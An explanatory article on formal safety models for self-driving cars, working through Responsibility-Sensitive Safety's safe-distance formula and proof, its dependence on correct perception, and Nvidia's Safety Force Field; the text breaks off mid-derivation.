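# Formal driving-safety rules and their dependence on correct perception: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the Safety Force Field

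## Self-driving cars, rule checks and perception errors

In a self-driving car, software interprets the sensor data, chooses a path and speed, and controls the steering and brakes. Showing that this software is safe through road tests alone takes an impractical amount of driving, because fatal accidents are rare. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) estimate that verifying a target of one fatal accident per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and the tests would have to start again after any change to the planning code.

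Three researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, introduced Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in a paper. The chipmaker Nvidia has a similar model, the Safety Force Field (SFF). Both are rule models, which are sets of formal driving rules with a proof that obeying them avoids collisions. The proofs hold only if other road users behave within stated limits and the car's own picture of the road is right. The second condition is the more difficult one, because the picture comes from software that nobody has proved correct.

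### From sensors to brakes

Roboticists describe a self-driving car's work as a repeating cycle. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) calls the stages See, Think and Act; the RSS paper calls them Sense, Plan and Act. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects with their positions, speeds and types. That list, together with lanes, speed limits, rights of way and traffic lights, makes up the world model. The driving policy uses the world model to pick an action, such as a braking rate for the next second. A controller carries out the action through the motor, steering and brakes, the car moves, and the sensors deliver new data. Mobileye's driving policy runs every 100 milliseconds, in which time a car at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) travels three metres.

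The detector in *Foundation4D* (2026), a camera-based perception model from Nvidia, gives an idea of what one entry in the list holds. For each object it produces scores for 12 classes (automobile, heavy truck, person, rider, stroller and animal are among them), the centre and dimensions of a box around the object, the direction the box faces, and its velocity along the ground. It covers 150 metres ahead of the car and 108 metres behind. A tracking step then links the boxes from one moment to the next, so that the same pedestrian keeps the same identity. With invented values, the entry for a woman walking towards the kerb might look like this:

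| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Identity number | 47 |
| Class scores | person 0.91, rider 0.06, the rest lower |
| Centre of box | 32.0 m ahead, 3.5 m to the right |
| Dimensions | 0.6 m long, 0.6 m wide, 1.7 m high |
| Heading | left, across the road |
| Velocity | 1.4 m/s to the left |

In a modular system like this, later stages work from these numbers and do not go back to the images. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software, names the build-up of errors as a weakness of the design, because a detection mistake passes into tracking and then into the forecast of where the object will go.

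Some newer systems use end-to-end networks, which map sensor data directly to a planned path without producing an explicit list of objects. Stratil and colleagues count Wayve and Nvidia among the companies that use them. Without the object list, the network is harder to explain and validate, and a rule model has no distances to check. A car that combines such a network with a rule model therefore needs a separate source of object positions.

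### Why nobody can fully specify "detect every pedestrian"

Braking distance can be specified exactly. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ stops after a distance of $v^2/2a$, so at 30 m/s and 10 m/s² it needs 45 metres. The formula also covers speeds that no test driver has tried. One programmer can implement it and another can check the result.

No formula completely defines a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, tried some candidates. Anything upright with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, all properly connected, is very probably a pedestrian. But that description excludes people in wheelchairs, people with one arm, and anyone whose head is behind a signpost. "Less than 8 feet tall" fits practically every pedestrian, but it also fits dustbins. The first description also requires definitions of "leg" and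 "torso" in terms of pixels, and nobody has complete definitions of those either.

Defining terms more carefully helps a little. Czarnecki and Salay (2018), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, define a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This probably includes a wheelchair user, but a man halfway out of a parked car is a hard case. The definition also doesn't tell a programmer how to find him in an image.

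Engineers therefore use examples to train a neural network, which is a program with a very large number of adjustable values. Training changes those values until the network's outputs come close to the answers that go with the examples. The training data for *Foundation4D* consisted of roughly 695 hours of driving, in clips of about 12 seconds. People drew the object boxes for two of its three collections of clips, and a lidar-based labelling program drew them for the third. The standard version of the detector proposes 900 candidate objects for each moment. Training matches each labelled box to a different candidate, penalises the differences between them, and teaches the network to treat the remaining candidates as background.

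Learning from examples works well enough that most of computer vision now relies on it, but it does not provide a specification that covers all the cases outside the examples. Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification because it is finite, may not be representative, and tends to include few dangerous situations, which are rare. They also found that without a specification, only about half of the verification and testing methods recommended by ISO 26262, the main safety standard for car electronics, still apply. This is true even if engineers can read the program's inner workings, which they mostly can't with neural networks. Newer standards address machine learning directly, but *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) reviews them and concludes that they still do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

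*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a safety case for an emergency-braking system. The system's recognition component must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios whenever the radar estimates a time to collision below four seconds. The developers could check the four-second threshold against braking distances, but there is no similar check for what counts as a pedestrian. To prevent braking for things that are not there, the component must also reject false input that does not resemble the training data, so the training examples have become part of the specification.

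Mobileye argues in its published safety methodology that perception has a clear ground truth. Two people asked whether there is a car in front of the vehicle will give the same answer, so engineers can count the errors. The company considers driving policy less clear-cut, because two sensible people can disagree about whether to yield at a junction. The claim about perception seems right for most single scenes, although Czarnecki and Salay list disagreement among human labellers as one source of uncertainty. But counting errors only requires a judgment about each recorded scene, while a proof would need a statement that covers every scene in advance.

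### What a rule model does while the car drives

A driving policy may contain learned parts and is usually too complicated to prove correct. A rule model avoids this problem by continually checking the policy's proposed actions and overriding them when necessary. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes an RSS rule as a condition on the present situation paired with a response, such as braking, that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition still holds.

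Hasuo fits the condition and the response into an existing design, the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it as a way to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems. A high-performance controller does the normal driving, with no guarantee of safety, and a simpler baseline controller carries out the response when needed. A decision module keeps testing the condition, switches to the baseline controller when the condition is about to fail, and switches back once it is restored. For example, suppose the driving policy proposes to hold 30 m/s behind a lorry that is slowing down. The decision module takes the gap and the two speeds from the world model and finds that the gap is about to become too short, so the ego vehicle (the self-driving car whose decisions the rules check) brakes regardless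 of the proposal.

This design is attractive because engineers can prove safety properties of a car even when its driving policy is a black box, since the safety argument depends only on the decision module and the baseline controller. But the design guards against errors in the driving policy, not in perception. If the policy and the decision module use the same world model, neither can respond to a pedestrian missing from it.

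Perception also matters because the condition in an RSS rule may refer only to present quantities, so that the car can test it on the spot. Hasuo regards this as a crucial feature of the method because it turns a question about future safety into a condition the car can check now. The whole guarantee therefore depends on a few numbers that perception has just produced.

A proof of this kind is conditional. Suppose an engineer proves that a bridge will carry any lorry of up to 20 tonnes, and a driver crosses after a weighbridge shows 18 tonnes. If the reading is correct, the bridge will certainly hold. If the weighbridge reads four tonnes low, the lorry weighs 22 tonnes and the proof, though still correct, does not apply. The bridge may hold anyway, but the proof no longer gives a reason to expect it.

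Some premises of a rule model concern the behaviour of other road users. Hasuo's version of the basic RSS rule assumes that the car in front brakes no harder than a stated maximum, and excludes cases such as a comet hitting that car and stopping it instantly. These premises are explicit, and regulators can debate the numbers. The rule also depends on the world model having the correct gap between the cars, but this premise receives much less attention in the proof.

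### Four ways the world model can be wrong

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sort the mistakes of a sensing system into four types:

- A missed object is a real object with no entry in the world model. A car has broken down in the ego vehicle's lane at dusk, perception does not list it, and the ego vehicle keeps its speed.
- A ghost object is an entry with no real object behind it. Steam from a manhole becomes a vehicle in the list, and the ego vehicle brakes hard in front of a van.
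- A measurement error is a wrong position or speed for an object that perception did detect. The car ahead is doing 15 m/s, its entry has 20, and a gap that is too short passes the check.
- A semantic error is a wrong type, lane or meaning. Perception finds the traffic light and reports green when it is red.

Types of perception error can overlap. In an example from the RSS paper, the ego vehicle drives at 30 m/s and a stopped vehicle stands 150 metres ahead. If the stopped vehicle is in the same lane and there is no time to change lanes, the ego vehicle must immediately start braking at 3 m/s² or more. If the stopped vehicle is on the side of the road, no strong braking is needed. The two positions are five metres apart, little more than 3 percent of the distance to the stopped vehicle, so a modest measurement error places that vehicle in the wrong lane, which is also a semantic error. *Fault-Tolerant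 Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) similarly notes that a large position error can amount to a missed object in the true place plus a ghost object in the false one. *PEM* (2023), a model of perception errors for virtual testing, has a separate category for changes in errors over time, because a system can detect an object and then lose it.

The direction of a perception error matters as much as its type. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups missed objects with the distance and speed errors that make an unsafe situation look safe, and ghosts with the errors that make a safe situation look unsafe. Errors in the second group can also cause harm, as the van example shows. Engineers cannot simply tune one group away, because a detector normally reports only candidates whose score passes a cut-off, and lowering the cut-off to detect more faint pedestrians also lets in more ghosts.

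Occlusion is a different problem from all four. If a child stands behind a parked van, out of every sensor's line of sight, the world model has no entry for her, just as with a missed object. But it does have an entry for the van, so the software can work out which patch of road the van hides, and the driving policy can slow down in case a child is there. The RSS rules for occlusion require the ego vehicle to allow for a road user in any hidden spot, moving at any reasonable speed.

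When the perception system misses an object in plain view, the world model contains no hidden area there and treats the space the object occupies as free. The ordinary RSS rules apply to an object from its "exposure time", the first moment at which nothing blocks the line between it and the ego vehicle. Exposure time depends on geometry, regardless of whether the car detects the object. If the network overlooks a pedestrian on an open, sunlit road, the rules therefore still require the car to respond, but nothing in the world model triggers the response.

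Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first set out their driving policy assuming a "utopic sensing state" that represents the world faithfully, and addressed sensing mistakes separately. Hasuo also lists errors in perceived values among the open problems for RSS. Even if the rule is sound, its proof is valid and the car obeys it, the car can still hit someone its sensing system failed to detect.

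## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: the distances, the required response and the proof

On a busy motorway, a car in the middle lane has vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides. If one of them swerves into it, it may have no way to avoid the crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this case to argue that a safety model should not aim for a self-driving car that never has a collision, since only a car that stayed in the car park could meet that goal. RSS has the weaker goal that the ego vehicle should never cause a collision and should be careful enough to make up for reasonable mistakes by other drivers.

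The idea of reasonable care comes from tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. Under its "duty of care", people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Courts decide what is reasonable case by case, and their answers change over the years. A computer needs the answer in advance, so RSS replaces the courts' judgment with definitions based on distances, speeds and accelerations.

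Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted these definitions to be sound, useful and efficiently verifiable. Sound definitions agree with how people interpret the duty of care, and the researchers also wanted to prove that no collisions would happen if everybody followed them. Useful definitions do not make the car drive so defensively that it blocks traffic. For example, a car that changed lanes only when no other driver had to adjust would never change lanes in dense traffic. Efficiently verifiable definitions let engineers prove that the car follows them without simulating everything that might happen afterwards. This is difficult for many possible definitions, because a harmless-looking action can lead to a crash much later.

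The model formalises five rules that most people learn when they learn to drive:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way when another driver fails to give it.
4. Be careful where you can't see.
5. Avoid a crash whenever you can do so without causing another.

Hasuo proves that the RSS rule for following another car prevents collisions. He argues only informally that the rule respects these five principles, because nobody has stated them precisely enough for a proof. The claim that RSS captures the duty of care is therefore a matter of judgment.

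### The safe distance behind another car

The formula for the first rule comes from a bad case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The ego vehicle takes a short time to react, and in the worst case it is speeding up during that time. It then brakes, but less hard than the car in front. The safe distance is the smallest gap that prevents a collision in this case.

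The formula uses two speeds and four parameters. The right-hand column gives example values, with both cars travelling at 108 km/h.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $v_r$ | speed of the rear car, here the ego vehicle | 30 m/s |
| $v_f$ | speed of the front car | 30 m/s |
| $\rho$ | response time, the longest delay before the rear car brakes | 0.5 s |
| $a_{\text{max,accel}}$ | the most the rear car may accelerate during that delay | 2 m/s² |
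| $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ | the least the rear car will brake after the delay | 4 m/s² |
| $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ | the most the front car will brake | 8 m/s² |

The labels "min" and "max" can be confusing. The calculation uses only $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ for the ego vehicle's braking, although the vehicle may brake harder. Hasuo describes the same parameter as the hardest braking that is still comfortable.

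The front car needs $v_f^2/2a_{\text{max,brake}}$ to stop, which is 900/16, or 56.25 metres. The ego vehicle covers 15 metres in half a second at its original speed, plus 0.25 metres because it is accelerating, and is then doing 31 m/s. Braking from 31 m/s at 4 m/s² takes another 961/8, or 120.125 metres. In total the ego vehicle travels 135.375 metres and the front car 56.25, so the gap at the start has to make up the difference of 79.125 metres. With symbols in place of the numbers, this is the formula that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give as Lemma 2:

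$$d_{\min}=\max\left\{0,\ v_r\rho+\tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{max,accel}}\,\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+\rho\, a_{\text{max,accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right\}$$

When the front car is much faster than the ego vehicle, the subtraction gives a negative number. The "max" then sets the minimum distance to zero, so any gap is safe.

Comparing the two stopping points is enough in this scenario because the cars cannot touch earlier, while both are still moving. Until the front car stops, it loses speed faster than the ego vehicle, so once the ego vehicle is faster, it stays faster and the gap only shrinks. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. In the example, the front car stops after 3.75 seconds, with the ego vehicle 40.5 metres behind it and still doing 18 m/s. The ego vehicle stops 8.25 seconds after the start, just as the gap reaches zero.

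This reasoning assumes that the ego vehicle brakes less hard than the front car. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) gives a corrected equation for edge cases outside the original analysis.

### Dangerous situations and the proper response

In RSS, calling a situation dangerous means only that the gap is shorter than the safe distance. With the example's parameters, a car 70 metres behind another at 30 m/s is in a dangerous situation, although many drivers would feel comfortable there.

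A situation can become dangerous even when the gap barely changes. Suppose the ego vehicle is 85 metres behind a car, both are doing 30 m/s, and the front car slows to 28 m/s. The front car can now stop in a shorter distance, so the safe distance rises from 79.1 to 86.4 metres, and the gap of about 85 metres is too short. The danger threshold is the moment when the gap becomes shorter than the safe distance.

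From the danger threshold on, the ego vehicle must carry out a proper response. During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate by more than $a_{\text{max,accel}}$. After that, it must brake at a rate of at least $a_{\text{min,brake}}$ until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it must not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The front car must not brake harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

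The response in the example is firm braking at 4 m/s², half the rate at which the front car might be braking. Hasuo points out that proper responses can still reduce comfort and increase fuel use. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed the constraints for extreme cases and would prefer a driving policy that rarely triggers them.

### The proof

The proof works by induction, showing that safety up to one moment always extends to a later one. It divides a drive into stretches, each beginning in a situation that is not dangerous.

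The first stretch begins when the ego vehicle sets off. RSS forbids setting off in a dangerous situation, so the vehicle starts at a safe distance. If the situation never becomes dangerous, there is no collision, because the gap must fall below the safe distance before it can reach zero.

Suppose the situation becomes dangerous. In a single lane, gaps and speeds change continuously, so the gap is exactly at the limit when the ego vehicle starts its proper response. The formula already allows for the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum and the ego vehicle first accelerates and then brakes at its minimum. Any milder behaviour leaves more room, so the cars do not collide during the response.

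If the response ends with a safe distance, the next stretch begins at once. If it ends with the ego vehicle at a standstill, the vehicle waits until the distance is safe, and the next stretch begins when it sets off. No stretch contains a collision and each one leads to another, so the ego vehicle never hits the car in front.

The argument assumes nothing about the other driver except that the front car never brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ and never reverses. RSS meets its goal of efficient verification because the ego vehicle doesn't have to predict what the other driver will do. Engineers only have to check that the ego vehicle compares the gap with the formula and brakes when it should.

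When Hasuo wrote his introduction in 2022, no computer had checked the published proofs. He suggested using an interactive theorem prover such as KeYmaera X, which handles systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, did this for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other in one lane. Their proof for the same-direction case relies on the fact that, at every moment of the drive, if the ego vehicle braked at its minimum rate and the front car at its maximum, the ego vehicle would stop no further along the road than the front car.

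The distance is also provably minimal. If the cars start with a gap even slightly shorter than the formula gives, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. The formula therefore requires no more distance than its assumptions make necessary, but it leaves no margin for measurement error.

Strauss and Mitsch left sideways motion for future work. It is harder than motion along the lane because a car can change direction sideways without stopping, whereas it has to stop before it can reverse. Their model of motion also ignores tyre friction. It has no perception stage, since the test for a safe distance uses the cars' true positions and speeds.

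### Checking one road user at a time

In RSS, the ego vehicle works out its proper response to each road user separately, with one short calculation for each, instead of planning for all of them together. Each calculation gives an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies all the others. For example, if the ego vehicle must brake at 4 m/s² for a lorry ahead but could accelerate at 2 m/s² for a motorcycle further ahead, it brakes at 4 m/s².

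This works because no rule requires the ego vehicle to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider what would happen if RSS also required a driver to accelerate a little when another car came up fast from behind. A driver with a braking car in front and a fast car behind would then have to brake and accelerate at once. The software would have to consider all the vehicles together to resolve such conflicts, which would take more computing, and the proof would need a different technique.

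The price is that the ego vehicle does nothing special about the fast car behind. It relies on that driver to brake.

### Sideways distance and right of way

Cars never drive in a perfectly straight line, so RSS allows for small fluctuations in its definition of a safe lateral (sideways) distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is drifting. The distance is safe if this leaves a small margin $\mu$ between them. With invented values of 0.5 seconds for the response time, 0.2 m/s² for sideways acceleration, 0.8 m/s² for sideways braking and 10 centimetres for the margin, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s towards a neighbour that is not drifting needs about 63 centimetres.

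On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only if the distance is unsafe both along the road and across it. Two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes have no gap along the road, but they are not in danger as long as they keep enough distance sideways. If they drift too close, both must stop drifting. If one car is behind another in the same lane and the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake. In each case, the cars respond to whichever distance became unsafe last.

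Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the inductive proof to this setting, but with a stronger condition. In a single lane, the ego vehicle can avoid hitting the car in front as long as that car stays within its limits, whereas on several lanes the theorem guarantees no collisions only if all cars respond properly. If a driver cuts in right in front of the ego vehicle and keeps coming, that driver has broken the rules and the theorem no longer applies. The fifth rule then requires the ego vehicle to look for an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or moving aside, that would avoid the crash if the other car carried on as it was. The manoeuvre must not break the proper response to anyone else, and sometimes no such manoeuvre exists.

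At junctions, RSS gives one route priority over another. A car on the route without priority must normally be able to stop before it enters the other route. But if it has already pulled out, and the car with priority has enough room to brake, the car with priority must brake. Traffic lights work the same way. A green light gives a route priority, but it does not permit a driver to hit a car that is stuck in the junction.

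This can have the odd result that RSS blames only the driver with priority for a crash in which the other driver ignored the right of way. Mobileye accepts this in *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios*, which applies the rules to 37 types of crash from the US road safety agency that together cover about 99.4 percent of crashes involving light vehicles. The company defends the result as cautious, arguing that the rules should never clear a self-driving car that people would blame.

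Under the RSS rules for pedestrians, a vehicle can hit someone without being responsible for the collision. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a crossing with a red light and the ego vehicle has a green one. The vehicle may assume that she will stay on the pavement and drive at normal speed. If she steps out while it is still far enough away to stop, it must brake. If she steps out when it is too close to stop and it hits her, it is not responsible under RSS.

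### Road users hidden from view

The fourth rule requires drivers to be careful where their view is blocked. It formalizes a common reply to drivers who say they couldn't see the person they hit, which is that they should have been more careful. The most careful policy would be to assume that every hidden spot contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed, but a car waiting beside a building could then never join the main road, because a fast enough car might always be approaching behind the wall.

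RSS therefore lists situations that a driver may treat as unreasonable and ignore, such as a hidden car travelling above a set speed. If the developers set that limit at 20 m/s for the main road, the ego vehicle must edge out slowly enough to be safe against a car doing 20 m/s, but it need not allow for one doing 35 m/s. A similar limit on how fast a hidden child might run out lets the vehicle pass parked cars without slowing to a crawl. These limits depend on the road and, like the braking parameters, come from human judgment.

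The other kind of unreasonable situation could only arise because somebody broke the rules. Suppose the ego vehicle is following a car that hides a stationary vehicle further ahead, and the car in front swerves at the last moment. To avoid a collision at 30 m/s, even with strong braking at 10 m/s², the ego vehicle would have to stay about 45 metres behind every car it follows. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that motorway drivers commonly keep much less. RSS therefore lets the ego vehicle assume that the driver in front is also keeping a safe distance. If that assumption is wrong, the ego vehicle must still brake or swerve as soon as it can see the obstacle, but it may hit it anyway. Nobody is then clearly responsible, because the driver who broke the rules was not in the collision.

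The full occlusion rule requires the ego vehicle to respond properly to every road user it observes and to any that might be hidden, except in unreasonable situations. The vehicle must also not create unreasonable situations for others through its own speed, for instance by coming fast out of a side road where they cannot see it.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then prove that if all road users follow these rules, no collisions can occur, even when some vehicles are hidden from others. They use induction on the distance between two road users to show that each road user behaves as if it could observe all the others. At 10 centimetres, two road users must observe each other. If two road users farther apart fail to respond to each other, a third must be blocking the view between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other and responds properly to both, and from this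 the proof derives a contradiction.

The proof depends on perception in those steps. It assumes that an object 10 centimetres away "must be observed", and that the only reason for failing to respond to an object is that something else blocks the view of it. Both assumptions, like the definition of exposure time, concern lines of sight rather than what the software detects.

The response time $\rho$ can cover perception errors that are only delays. If the software needs time to notice that the car in front is braking, engineers can include that time in $\rho$. But the safe distance grows quickly as $\rho$ increases. In the example, raising $\rho$ from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds increases the distance to 127.1 metres. No value of $\rho$ covers an object that the software never detects.

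### What the parameters cost

Every parameter is a compromise between soundness and usefulness. The table changes one value of the 30 m/s example at a time.

| Assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| Original values | 79.1 m |
| Response time of 1 s instead of 0.5 | 102.8 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes by at least 6 m/s² instead of 4 | 39.1 m |
| Front car brakes by at most 6 m/s² instead of 8 | 60.4 m |
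| Front car brakes by at most 12 m/s² | 97.9 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 135.4 m |

In the last row, the ego vehicle follows every moving car as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this limit to show that perfect soundness would make normal traffic impossible. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the point with a race car. To rule out every rear-end crash, a self-driving car would always have to keep the distance needed behind the vehicle with the best brakes on the road. Human drivers instead assume that the car in front will brake about as hard as ordinary cars do.

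With the original values, the safe distance is 2.6 seconds of driving, more than the two-second rule. If all cars in a lane were five metres long and kept that distance at 30 m/s, the lane would carry about 1,280 cars an hour. With gaps of 45 metres, it would carry 2,160. The most effective way to shorten the distance is to assume harder braking by the ego vehicle, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect self-driving cars to respond faster and brake better than people. But a car that relies on braking at 6 m/s² must be able to do so on any road surface it uses, so the researchers allow different values for wet roads, ice and snow.

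RSS's developers want regulators to set the parameter values, because these define what drivers may assume about each other. This seems right, since no theorem can determine how much risk people should accept to keep traffic moving. But regulators would also need data on how hard real cars brake, because the proof covers only front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less and doesn't estimate how many brake harder.

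The safe distance depends on how the car brakes as well as how hard. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) adapts RSS to cars with human drivers. It allows any braking pattern that engineers can describe in advance, and proposes one in which the brakes come on gradually, which requires a longer safe distance. At 30 m/s, leaving out the response time, the safe distance is 56.3 metres if the car brakes at 4 m/s² at once, and 85.6 metres if braking builds up by 2 m/s² each second until it reaches 4 m/s².

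The gentler braking makes false alarms less harmful, so engineers can tune the detector to miss fewer real cars. Conventional emergency braking acts in the last second or two before a crash and brakes hard, so braking for a ghost object (a false detection) can get the car hit from behind. Manufacturers therefore tune these systems to react to almost no ghosts and accept more missed objects.

*Vision Zero* estimates that full adoption of RSS could eliminate at least 99 percent of accidents. The figure follows from an assumption that hardware failures, software bugs and perception mistakes would cause accidents in fewer than one in 100 dangerous situations, so it is not evidence of how well perception works. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that an accident in one of every 100 dangerous situations would be far too many for a self-driving car.

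### Software, standards and current uses

In 2019 Gaßmann and colleagues presented an open C++ library that implements some of the RSS rules, and Hasuo notes that it works with simulation environments such as Baidu's Apollo. Coverage is still a problem, because each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, and there are a huge number of scenarios. In China, an industry alliance for intelligent transport approved standard 0116-2019, which is based on RSS and, according to Mobileye, uses the model's definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response.

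The main international standard in this area is IEEE 2846, which the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published in April 2022. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) describes a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider when they build a safety model. These assumptions cover how other road users can reasonably be expected to behave, such as the hardest braking to expect from the car in front. The standard also lists features that safety models have in common and gives methods for checking whether a model takes the minimum assumptions into account. It does not require RSS or any other particular formula.

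IEEE explicitly excludes "sources of uncertainty, such as prediction or perception errors" from the standard's scope, and adds that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system in all scenarios. A company could therefore follow the standard fully and still have a car that fails to detect pedestrians.

According to the working group's status report for May 2026, IEEE (2026) had just published 2846a, an amendment that adds scenarios and road users to the standard. Like the original standard, the amendment leaves perception errors out of scope. A companion document, IEEE 3321, appeared in April 2025 and gives advice on choosing relevant scenarios and suitable values for the assumptions. The group's eight voting members in May 2026 included Nvidia, Waymo and Zoox, but not Mobileye.

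Researchers now often use RSS to judge driving rather than control it. Hasuo describes how the actual gap minus the safe distance can serve as a safety score, which becomes negative when a car breaks the rule. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies the distinction between safe and dangerous situations to driving services that do part of their computing outside the car.

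*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a score based on RSS to create difficult tests. The program controls the simulated traffic around a self-driving car and looks for situations in which the car crashes but could physically have avoided it. The original RSS distances were too cautious for this because they would have excluded many near-crashes that a good driver could still escape. The researchers therefore removed the response time and assumed that both vehicles brake as hard as they physically can. Their method raised collision rates in the tests by 6.2 percentage points, and training the driving software on the new scenarios reduced its crashes.

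In *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors*, Pruekprasert and Nakadai (2025) applied the following-distance rule to air taxis flying one behind another and compared it with a fixed minimum separation. The fixed separation prevented collisions only while all the aircraft kept to the speed limits. The RSS rule also prevented collisions when aircraft exceeded those limits, but in normal conditions it could require larger gaps, so fewer aircraft could use the route.

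## Nvidia's Safety Force Field

Nvidia's Safety Force Field (SFF) starts from one principle, whereas RSS formalises five rules of good driving. Nvidia announced SFF on 18 March 2019 in a press release, which TMCnet (2019) reprinted. In the release, David Nistér, Nvidia's vice president for self-driving software, compared cars equipped with SFF to magnets that repel each other.

*An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee and colleagues, 2019) says, roughly, that road users should carry out a safety procedure, or something equally good, before it is too late. Most of the theory consists of exact definitions of "safety procedure", "equally good" and "too late". As with RSS, the aim is only that the ego vehicle never contributes to an unsafe situation.

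### Safety procedures and claimed sets

Suppose a car is driving towards a wall, and its safety procedure is to brake quickly and firmly until it stops. SFF allows any driving up to the last moment at which this procedure would still stop the car short of the wall. Passengers would find such late braking unpleasant, but Nistér and colleagues want a minimum constraint that guarantees safety, and they leave comfort to the driving policy.

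Moving road users are harder to handle because their position changes over time. Nistér and colleagues plot position horizontally and time vertically. A wall becomes a vertical strip because it stays in place. A braking car traces a slanting band that turns vertical when the car stops. Two objects collide if their shapes meet on this plot, because they are then in the same place at the same time.

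The safety procedure sets only a minimum for braking, and a car may brake harder. A second schedule gives the hardest braking that is physically possible. The claimed set is all the space the car might occupy, from now until it has stopped, if its braking stays between these two extremes. Engineers can also draw the car's outline slightly too large to leave a margin around it.

Every safety procedure brings the road user to a full stop in finite time. Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, a reference page on measures of traffic danger, formally describes the procedure as a set of control policies that each do this. The calculation therefore has an end point, and Ng explains in *DRIVE Labs* that the software simulates all objects until they have stopped, after which they can no longer collide.

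"Too late" is the moment when two claimed sets begin to overlap. From then on, the two road users might collide even if both carried out their safety procedures.

### One car following another

Nistér and colleagues give no braking rates, so this example uses those from the RSS example. Both cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a straight road. The safety procedure requires braking of at least 4 m/s², and neither car can brake harder than 8 m/s².

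The follower travels furthest, 112.5 metres, if it brakes at only 4 m/s². The lead car travels least, 56.25 metres, if it brakes at 8 m/s². The claimed sets touch when the gap between the follower's front bumper and the lead car's rear bumper equals the difference, which is also 56.25 metres. The RSS formula gives the same distance if the response time is zero, but 79.1 metres if it is half a second, because RSS includes the delay in the rule. SFF specifies only when the braking must take effect, so a manufacturer whose system is slow to react has to send the command earlier.

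At a gap of 56.25 metres, the follower must do at least as well as its safety procedure. SFF tests this with a perturbation analysis, which calculates how different actions would change the overlap. The table shows four actions the follower could take for the next tenth of a second. All distances are from the follower's front bumper at the start, so the lead car's rear bumper could stop as close as 112.5 metres.

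| Follower's action for 0.1 s | Where it could then stop at 4 m/s² | Effect on the claimed sets | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold its speed | 115.5 m | overlap by 3 m | no |
| Brake at 2 m/s² | 114.0 m | overlap by 1.5 m | no |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 112.5 m | just touch | yes |
| Brake at 6 m/s² | 111.0 m | 1.5 m apart | yes |

The same test gives a different result for the lead car. If it holds its speed for a tenth of a second, its nearest stopping point moves three metres further from the car behind. If it brakes at 8 m/s², the point stays where it was. The lead car may therefore do either, and must only not brake harder than the maximum. SFF doesn't need a separate rule making the car behind responsible, because this follows from the geometry.

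If two cars approach each other in the same lane, each at 30 m/s, their claimed sets touch when the cars are 225 metres apart, the sum of their stopping distances. If either car holds its speed, the overlap grows, so both must brake.

### The safety potential and the proof

The safety potential is a number that is zero when two claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. Nistér and colleagues leave the exact formula open. One option they suggest is to add up, for each road user, the time from the first contact between the claimed sets until that road user would have stopped.

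If the gap in the example is only 50 metres, and the lead car brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower at 4 m/s², the follower hits the lead car after 5.7 seconds at 7.1 m/s. Without the lead car in the way, the follower would have taken another 1.8 seconds to stop, so its share of the potential is 1.8 seconds. At a gap of 40 metres, the impact speed rises to 11.4 m/s and the share to 2.9 seconds, so a higher potential corresponds to a harder crash.

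Let $x_A$ and $x_B$ be the states of two road users, meaning their positions, directions and speeds, and let $\rho_{AB}$ be the safety potential between them. The chain rule of calculus splits the change in the potential into two parts:

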